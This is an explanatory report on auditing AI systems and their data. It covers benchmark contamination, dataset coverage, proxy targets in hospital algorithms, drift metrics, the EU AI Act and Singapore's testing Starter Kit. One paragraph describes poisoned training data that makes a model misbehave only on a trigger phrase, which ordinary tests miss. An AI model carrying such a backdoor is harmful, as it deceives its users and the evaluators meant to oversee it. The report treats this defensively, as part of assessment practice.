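The rewriting can also fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that one automatic rewriting step left 57% to 93% of questions unchanged because it looked for phrases they did not contain. An assessor who compared a model's scores on the two nearly identical sets of questions would find almost no drop and might conclude that the model had not memorised the originals. Comparing the text of the two sets before the test would reveal the problem.

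Questions written after a model's training ended avoid contamination unless they copy older material, but they may be in the next model's training data. Private questions stay uncontaminated longer, but outsiders cannot check their answer keys, and a commercial model's developer may receive the questions whenever someone runs the test. OpenAI recommends password-protecting public test files and adding a distinctive string of text, called a canary, so that developers can filter the files out of training data.

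When the closed-book benchmark AA-Omniscience v1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the benchmark's private questions with their net scores on its public sample. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

Both figures are necessary because a 10-point gain by every model on the public questions would change the average difference but not the correlation. Together, they rule out a large, general advantage on the public questions. They also show that the two sets are about equally difficult for these models, so a later gap would be a useful sign of contamination.

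The comparison does not rule out the possibility that leaked questions raised an individual model's score. If one model gained 10 points on the public questions, the average difference across the 86 models would change by only 0.12 points. If the 86 scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation of 0.991 would still allow typical differences of about 4 points between a model's public score and the one predicted from its private score.

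The close match between the public and private scores also doesn't rule out problems that affect both sets equally. If the questions in both sets had leaked, both scores could be too high. Wrong answer keys could also be equally common in both sets, especially if the keys came from the same automated process that Jackson and colleagues used for the original benchmark. The public sample was also new, so most of the models had probably had no chance to train on it, and the match is weak evidence of how models will behave once the sample has been online for a year.

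## Unrepresentative, undocumented and changing data

A dataset with correct labels and no leaked test questions can still be unsuitable if it leaves out people the system will serve, records the wrong outcome or describes conditions that have since changed. Assessors look for these faults by comparing the data with something outside the dataset, such as a census, medical records or the latest inputs.

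### Coverage

To check coverage, an assessor lists the groups and situations that matter for the system's use and compares each one's share of the dataset with its share of the population served. The result depends on whom the system serves. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four US health systems. Black patients accounted for 66% of visits at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but only 5% at Oregon Health & Science University. A dataset that represents the Oregon patients well could therefore represent Emory's very badly.

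In very large datasets, significance tests flag differences in coverage that are too small to matter, as they do with selection rates. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* therefore uses that index to measure the size of the difference. Assessors also use it to measure drift.

The next step is to measure performance separately for each group. A small group may have too few cases for this, even if every group has the right share of the data. Wong and colleagues included all eligible adults at MetroHealth in Ohio over about a year, so the data closely matched the hospital's patients. The last column below gives the calculated 95% confidence interval for the alarm's sensitivity in each group, assuming it caught about 60% of the group's sepsis cases.

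| Race | Visits | Sepsis cases | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48,588 | 1,129 | 57–63% |
| Black | 44,521 | 560 | 56–64% |
| Asian | 1,200 | 30 | 42–75% |
| Other | 756 | 7 | 25–84% |

Wong and colleagues found no group for which the alarm worked disproportionately well or badly, but MetroHealth's seven cases in the "other" category are too few to support that conclusion for the category. At the same rate, MetroHealth would need about 30 years to record 200 such cases. Pooling all four health systems gives 275 cases, but the alarm's accuracy varied between systems, and the category combines American Indian, Middle Eastern, multiracial and other patients. A more practical solution is to collect extra cases from small groups for the test, then weight them by each group's actual share of patients when calculating the overall score.

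### Wrong targets

Many systems learn to predict a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted patients' health care costs.

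Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include worse access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Because of this gap, an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill Black patients were.

The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. Several common checks would have missed the bias. The selection rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

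| Check | Result | Would it reveal the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare selection rates | About 4.5% of Black and 2.8% of White patients | No, Black patients appear to have the advantage |
| Change the patient's race | No effect, because the software does not receive race | No |
| Compare scores with later costs, by race | At the median score, $5,147 for Black and $4,995 for White patients | No |
| Compare scores with health, by race | At the selection threshold, 4.8 chronic illnesses for Black and 3.8 for White patients | Yes |

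The successful check needs a measure of health that does not depend on cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues took theirs from medical records. Counts of illnesses can miss undiagnosed conditions in people who seldom see a doctor, but blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients at the same score.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

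They also trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Using an index of health and cost as the target reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

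### The Epic sepsis model

A proxy also weakened the first version of the sepsis alarm, which the software company Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

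Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on data from outside its development, 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The table gives reconstructed results at the alert threshold the researchers used.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
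| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Of the patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not promptly received antibiotics, so most of its correct alerts added little.

Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from different definitions. The Michigan team used stricter criteria for sepsis and removed scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

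In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In the test by Wong and colleagues, the new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same four health systems. When set to catch 60% of cases, it still had a precision of only 13% to 26%. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm staff with alerts. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

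Even the newer results may be too favourable. The test counted sepsis only in patients who received antibiotics and had a culture taken, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Some alerts may therefore have been scored as correct because of the care they prompted. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using the older alarm, which could have raised the earlier rate in the same way.

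### Missing values

Missing values are easy to count, but an assessor also needs to know why they are missing and what the system does with them. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) entered three years as the time since a patient's last hospital visit when no visit was on record, because a zero would have suggested that the patient had just been there.

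Leaving out cases with missing values can make a system look better than it is. The newer Epic model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The alarm's 60% sensitivity applies only to the other 69.9%. If the excluded cases count as missed, the sensitivity is about 42%.

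Blanks may also be more common in one group, so an assessor should count them by group and report how many cases the analysis left out.

### Where the data came from

Dataset documentation records who collected the data, when, from whom and how they labelled it. A provenance audit checks whether these records exist and are consistent with other evidence.

Training data is often undocumented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and found that only 7.1% listed their training datasets in the standard field. It also found that 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally describes a dataset's contents. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked at automatically generated lists of the components of Hugging Face models and found that about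 39% included dataset information. The two studies covered different sets of models, so the percentages do not conflict.

Well-known research datasets also have gaps in their documentation. *VIDS* (2026) scored four medical imaging datasets on how well they documented the origin of their data and labels, and the average was 8%. The paper proposes its own documentation standard, so the score partly reflects the lack of a common format. A separate publication had described the labelling process for one of the four, LIDC-IDRI.

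Documentation can also be misleading, and an auditor who checks only that it exists would miss this. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the material, although their own methods sections contradicted this.

If a developer does not disclose its training data, an outside assessor cannot compare the data's coverage with the population, inspect the labels or search for leaked test questions. The assessor can still measure the system's performance for each group, but may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from missing examples, a poor proxy or something else. Assessors also cannot assume that audits of disclosed data apply to undisclosed data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, notes that models with disclosed data may follow better or worse practices than other models.

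### Duplicated, machine-generated and poisoned data

A program can find exact duplicates by comparing records. Finding near-duplicates, such as two slightly different photographs of the same patient, requires a similarity score and a threshold. Copies that appear in both the training and test data are a form of contamination. Copies within a test set make its results look more certain than they are. For example, entering each of 500 cases twice makes the margin of error appear about 29% smaller.

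Machine-generated data can pass one model's mistakes on to another. Automated detectors have low precision when such data are rare, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* showed for synthetic images. Deleting everything they flag would therefore also remove many real examples. Reliable records of where the data came from would avoid this problem.

Poisoned data are examples that someone has deliberately added or altered to corrupt a model. They may teach the model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, so a test without that phrase will not reveal the problem. Random inspection can easily miss them too. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft European standard with separate clauses on poisoned data and poisoned labels, both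 linked to cybersecurity. Limiting who can change a dataset and logging every change may work better than searching for poisoned data afterwards.

### Measuring drift

A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the make-up of old and new data:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The sum covers every category of an input. Numerical inputs, such as age, first have to be divided into ranges. Suppose two categories were equally common but now make up 70% and 30% of cases:

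| Category | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 0.2 × ln 1.4 = 0.067 |
| B | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

By convention, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 indicates moderate drift and a higher value indicates large drift. These thresholds don't depend on sample size. If nothing has changed and the old sample is very large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of categories − 1) ÷ (number of new cases). With ten categories and 100 new cases, that is 0.09, just below the threshold for moderate drift.

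The PSI also examines one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, the shares of older patients and of patients with chest pain may stay the same while chest pain becomes more common among younger patients. To look for such changes, Williams and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old hospital visits from new ones. Its AUROC was 0.70, so the two sets of visits were noticeably different.

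### Drift and performance

Williams and colleagues built a model to predict which emergency patients would need admission, using visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, yet the model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 in the original period.

Drift can be harmless if the model stays accurate for each kind of patient. For example, a hospital may see more limb injuries while the chance that a given injury needs admission stays the same. A PSI that is high nearly all the time also gives staff little idea of when to act.

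Although its AUROC was stable, the model became less accurate at forecasting how many beds the hospital would need, which was its purpose. Its average error rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it stays the same if every estimated risk is too high by the same amount. With about 208 visits a day, an average error of less than four percentage points in the estimated risks is enough to cause this. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds a day.

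Performance can also fall without any visible change in the inputs. Suppose a hospital used to admit 60 of every 100 patients with chest pain, but a new clinic now treats half of those 60 without admitting them. If the same kinds of patient keep arriving, the PSI for every input is zero, but the model still predicts 60 admissions when only 30 occur.

A change in the base rate can also reduce precision. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* studied a US Veterans Health Administration tool that identifies patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the tool's sensitivity and precision fell and its false positive rate rose. The researchers linked the changes partly to a drop in how often those outcomes occurred, with pronounced shifts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

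The most direct check is to keep comparing predictions with actual outcomes. But *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (2025) notes that establishing the true outcome in medicine can take years and require extra tests. Monitoring the inputs is faster. *AEGIS* (2026) tested a drift detector on groups of patients from two hospitals. Its AUROC for telling the hospitals apart was 0.82 with 25 patients per group and 1.00 with 100 or more. At the chosen threshold, the detector raised no false alarms, but it needed groups of at least 500 to catch every difference. These results measure how well it detects differences between patient groups, and an assessor would still need outcomes to tell whether the predictions had become worse.

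### ISO/IEC 5259 and Article 10

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover data quality for machine learning in their 5259 series. Part 1 sets out the framework and terms, and Part 2 defines measures. According to BSI's *Data quality governance framework*, Part 3 sets management requirements, Part 4 covers processes, and Part 5 helps an organisation's leaders oversee data quality work.

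In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2024) list 23 data-quality characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance, representativeness and traceability. A program cannot measure all of them from the dataset alone. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) separates measures that software can calculate from those that need outside input, such as expert knowledge. Software can count blank fields, but checking whether a recorded age is correct requires a birth certificate or another reliable record.

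Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data used in high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The requirements will apply from 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers training, validation and test data, but only test data for systems that do not learn from data. Assessing each main requirement takes both measurement and judgement.

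| Requirement | What an assessor can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently representative | Each group's share and number of cases | Which groups matter and how many cases are enough |
| Free of errors, as far as possible | The error rate in a checked sample | How much correction is possible |
| Complete for the intended purpose | Blank values, by field and group | Whether the data omit something important altogether |
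| Stated assumptions about what the data measure | Agreement between a proxy and a better measure | Whether the proxy is acceptable |
| Known origin | The share of records with a documented source | Whether the documentation is accurate |

Of these requirements, stating assumptions is the most relevant to proxy labels. A developer that used health costs to represent health needs would have to say so, which would give an assessor a reason to compare the two. Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as the sepsis alerts may have done.

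Testing for such bias often requires sensitive data, such as data on race. The new *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport, who led the group drafting the European data standard, said in 2025 that the group was not standardising an earlier version of this permission, partly because nobody had worked out how to standardise "strictly necessary". A related draft standard on bias had a clause for measures of bias, which Davenport was still asking for help with.

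## Turning test results into a verdict

Assessors can turn an error rate into a verdict only after someone has decided how many errors are acceptable. Singapore's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models, has three steps: choose the risks and thresholds, run the tests, then analyse the results and keep monitoring.

Suppose Norvale, an invented city in the EU, buys an AI assistant for housing benefit. The assistant answers claimants' questions from the city's rulebook and recommends whether an officer should approve an application quickly or check it further.

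### Choosing risks and thresholds

IMDA advises assessors to start with how people will use the application. For each use, they decide which of five risks apply: hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and manipulation through hostile prompts. They then judge how severe and how likely the harm is. Norvale's claimants could lose their homes, which raises the severity. Officers review the recommendations, which makes harm less likely unless there are too many to review properly.

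The Kit has no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", usually a threshold of zero failures. For other risks, an assessor can compare the application with human performance, similar products or an earlier version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe responses by default, but even one failure on high-stakes advice leads to an investigation.

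IMDA also offers no standard benchmark for biased decisions. The definition of fairness, the characteristics that should affect the decision, and the acceptable outcomes all depend on the use. Ready-made hallucination tests would be of little use to Norvale. *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, from IMDA's non-profit subsidiary AI Verify Foundation, lists 17,487 general-knowledge questions and 276 about Singapore. Norvale has to write its own test, and it chose the numbers below itself.

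| Failure | Test | Sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about the rules | Compare answers with ones written by benefits officers | 600 questions based on real enquiries | 95% correct |
| Wrong answer that could cost someone their home | The same comparison, for evictions and urgent deadlines | 300 questions | No failures |
| Answer to a question the rulebook does not cover | Ask about other subjects, and about rules temporarily removed from the rulebook | 200 questions | 98% declined |
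| Failure to find the right rule | Compare the passages retrieved with those officers marked as relevant | The 600 questions about the rules | Right passage found for 98% |
| Unequal errors between groups | Parity test of how often eligible people face extra checks | 1,000 eligible citizens and 1,000 eligible non-citizens | Gap below 5 points, including the margin of error |
| Nationality changes the recommendation | Perturbation test that changes only the stated nationality | 1,000 pairs, plus 1,000 identical pairs as a control | At most 2 points more changes than in the control |

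IMDA recommends setting thresholds before the test, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results. An organisation may adjust them later if it has evidence for the change and documents it.

### How many tests are enough

As a minimum, IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of that size reveal common failures but can't rule out rarer ones. If a failure occurs at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

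*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If claimants ask Norvale's assistant 10,000 urgent questions a year, it could answer all 300 test questions correctly and still give about 100 dangerous answers a year. Bringing that possible number down to ten would take a perfect score on about 3,000 test questions. These would have to be distinct questions, because asking 30 questions in ten wordings each mostly tests the same 30 rules.

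The Kit incorrectly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence would require about 92,000.

Small samples also let weak systems pass by luck. An assistant with a true accuracy of 93% has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 95% on 200 questions, but only about a 3% chance on 600. If its developer can retake the 200-question test with new questions, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is about 60%. A report should state how many attempts the developer made.

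The parity test needs large groups for a similar reason. If about 10% of eligible people face extra checks, 200 people per group would give a margin of error of about 6 points, so even two groups with identical results could not meet the 5-point threshold.

### From scores to a decision

Norvale first tests only the assistant's outputs. The assistant answers all 300 urgent questions correctly and 576 of the 600 general ones, or 96%, so it passes both tests. IMDA recommends breaking such scores down by topic and reading the failures, partly because the grader may be wrong. Here the errors are real, and 9 of the 24 concern disability supplements, which only 60 of the general questions cover. Accuracy is 85% on that topic and 97% on the rest.

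Component tests, which examine the parts of the application separately, show the cause. The search tool missed the right passage for 15 of the 600 questions, above the threshold of 12. Seven of those 15 questions were among the nine about disability supplements that the model answered incorrectly. The rules for these supplements are in scanned tables that the tool cannot read. The model answered some of the other eight questions correctly without the right passage, which is why IMDA recommends component tests even when outputs look satisfactory.

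The two bias tests give different results. The assistant recommends extra checks for 12% of eligible non-citizens and 7% of eligible citizens. This 5-point gap exceeds its margin of error of 2.6 points, so the assistant fails the parity test. It passes the perturbation test, because its recommendation changes in 3.1% of the pairs with different nationalities, compared with 2.4% of the identical pairs. The assistant may be reacting to something that often goes with nationality, such as a short address history. IMDA suggests varying such indirect cues as well as the characteristic itself.

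Norvale could reasonably fix the search tool, repeat all the tests and release the question-answering part if it passes. It should hold back the recommendations until it has found and fixed the cause of the gap.

### After release

IMDA recommends testing again at regular intervals, when users raise a problem that the tests did not cover, and after a significant change, such as a new language model or new standing instructions. A routine review can use a small sample, but a significant change calls for rerunning the original tests. With 60 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a routine review could easily miss a fall to 93%.

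Norvale can also monitor live use. Officers could check a random sample of answers each week, and successful appeals would show where recommendations had gone wrong. Appeals alone are not enough, because many people who receive a wrong answer will never know they had grounds to appeal.

### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot learned

IMDA based much of the Kit on a trial of outside testing that it launched with the AI Verify Foundation in February 2025. According to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries; 12 were for internal users and 5 for external ones. The Foundation required each application to be live or intended to go live, and the tester to be a different organisation from the builder and the deployer.

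Participants found it harder to decide what to test and how to interpret the results than to run the tests and calculate scores, the AI Verify Foundation reports. None of them had suitable test data ready, and they rarely used standard benchmarks except to check external-facing applications for harmful content. Testers used model graders in 14 cases, human reviewers in 13 and fixed rules in 10, often in combination, according to the foundation. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

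In one of the Kit's case studies from the pilot, Resaro tested for hallucination in an assistant from the company Tookitaki that summarises alerts about possible money laundering. Resaro used 200 English cases, 100 Mandarin cases and 100 cases with realistic faults, such as missing values, and compared the facts in each summary with the correct ones.

Another assessment tested Mind Interview, a tool that scores job candidates' interview answers, for bias. The testing firm Asenion submitted identical answers from invented candidates of different sexes and races, then applied the four-fifths rule, as in audits under New York City's Local Law 144. Because the answers were identical, the test could not show whether the tool marks down ways of answering that are more common in one group.

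The pilot's executive summary gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence about how to test applications than about how reliable they are.

The pilot led to an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Its tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, but do not give regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports that the sandbox's projects have included sensitive uses in healthcare, recruitment and services involving minors. A test of a customer-service chatbot covered local sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that developers cannot simply copy safety filters from one application to another.

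### What NIST and the EU require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its 2024 supplement for generative AI, also voluntary, covers harmful bias and hallucination (under the name "confabulation"). Under the framework's guidance on testing, called Measure, organisations choose suitable methods and metrics and use them to evaluate the system. IMDA aligned the Starter Kit with this part of the framework.

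The EU AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions for use. Article 10 covers data. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists some systems that give access to essential public services as high-risk. Norvale's recommendations on benefit claims would probably count, but an assistant that only answered questions probably would not.

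| | Status | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Voluntary | The organisation, before testing |
| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and some public services | Binding from 2 December 2027 | The developer, subject to the "appropriate" standard |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in regulated products | Binding from 2 August 2028 | The developer, subject to the "appropriate" standard and product law |

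The two EU dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

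A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines what counts as appropriate accuracy.

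The European Union's amendment makes bias testing easier in one respect, because it extends the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Norvale could therefore run such tests itself instead of relying on the developer.

### Who checks the assessor

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including benefit decisions, the AI Act lets developers assess their own systems, although national authorities can investigate later. For some regulated products, such as many medical devices, an independent "notified body" does the assessment. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies.

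Voluntary testing has less oversight. Participants in the Singapore pilot asked for an accreditation scheme. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes plans for one, AI TAP, that will recognise testers with proven technical skills.

A skilled tester may still have a conflict of interest. The pilot requires the tester to be a separate organisation, but the company under test can choose and pay it. A tester that gives failing verdicts may lose business, because companies can look for a more lenient one. Some auditors who carried out New York City's bias audits said that clients had declined to publish results, which gives some reason for concern but does not prove that payment changed any verdict. Testers would have less incentive to be lenient if a buyer or regulator chose them and every result were published.

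Limited access can weaken even an independent assessment. An outsider who saw only the assistant's inputs and outputs could have found Norvale's wrong answers about disability supplements but might have blamed the language model instead of the search tool. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* lists fear of exposing proprietary systems and unclear regulation among the reasons few companies hire outside assessors. When the non-profit asked workshop participants how to increase demand, 46% of the 76 who responded chose legislation.

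### Why a pass can mislead

Test inputs may differ from real ones. Norvale's questions come from past enquiries, so they leave out people who never contacted the city, perhaps because they do not speak the language well. Each test also consists of a single question, whereas a real claimant may mention a change in income early in a long conversation and ask about eligibility ten messages later. IMDA warns that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to such conversations. It recommends adding red teaming, in which people or programs probe the system for weaknesses and adapt to its replies.

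An average score can also hide rare but serious harms. IMDA gives the example of an application that passes with 99% accuracy although the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. Separate thresholds for the worst failures help, but only if the assessor has anticipated those failures.

A verdict applies only to the version the assessor tested. If a supplier replaces the language model behind Norvale's assistant, the old scores may no longer apply, even if the city has changed nothing. The city would know when to test again if its contract required the supplier to give notice of model changes.

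### The case for imperfect assessments

Even a small test usually finds common failures. If an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong, a test of 50 independent questions has a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one error. Ontario's test of AI scribes used only two recordings, yet it revealed fabrications that the purchasing agency could have acted on.

Preparing for a test can be useful even before the test is run. IMDA argues that setting a threshold makes an organisation think explicitly about which risks it will accept. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, did not know where to begin. After working through its uses and risks with IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it identified incorrect emissions figures as its main risk and planned its tests around that.

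A weak test can do harm if a pass leads people to drop other safeguards, such as review by an officer. Whoever acts on a result therefore needs to know how far they can rely on it. France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They should then start with light tests, investigate further if these reveal a problem, and state the limitations in their report, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

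Another option is to grade the system instead of passing or failing it. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a method that rates several qualities separately on a five-level scale. Norvale's assistant could then receive a high rating for its answers and a low one for its recommendations.
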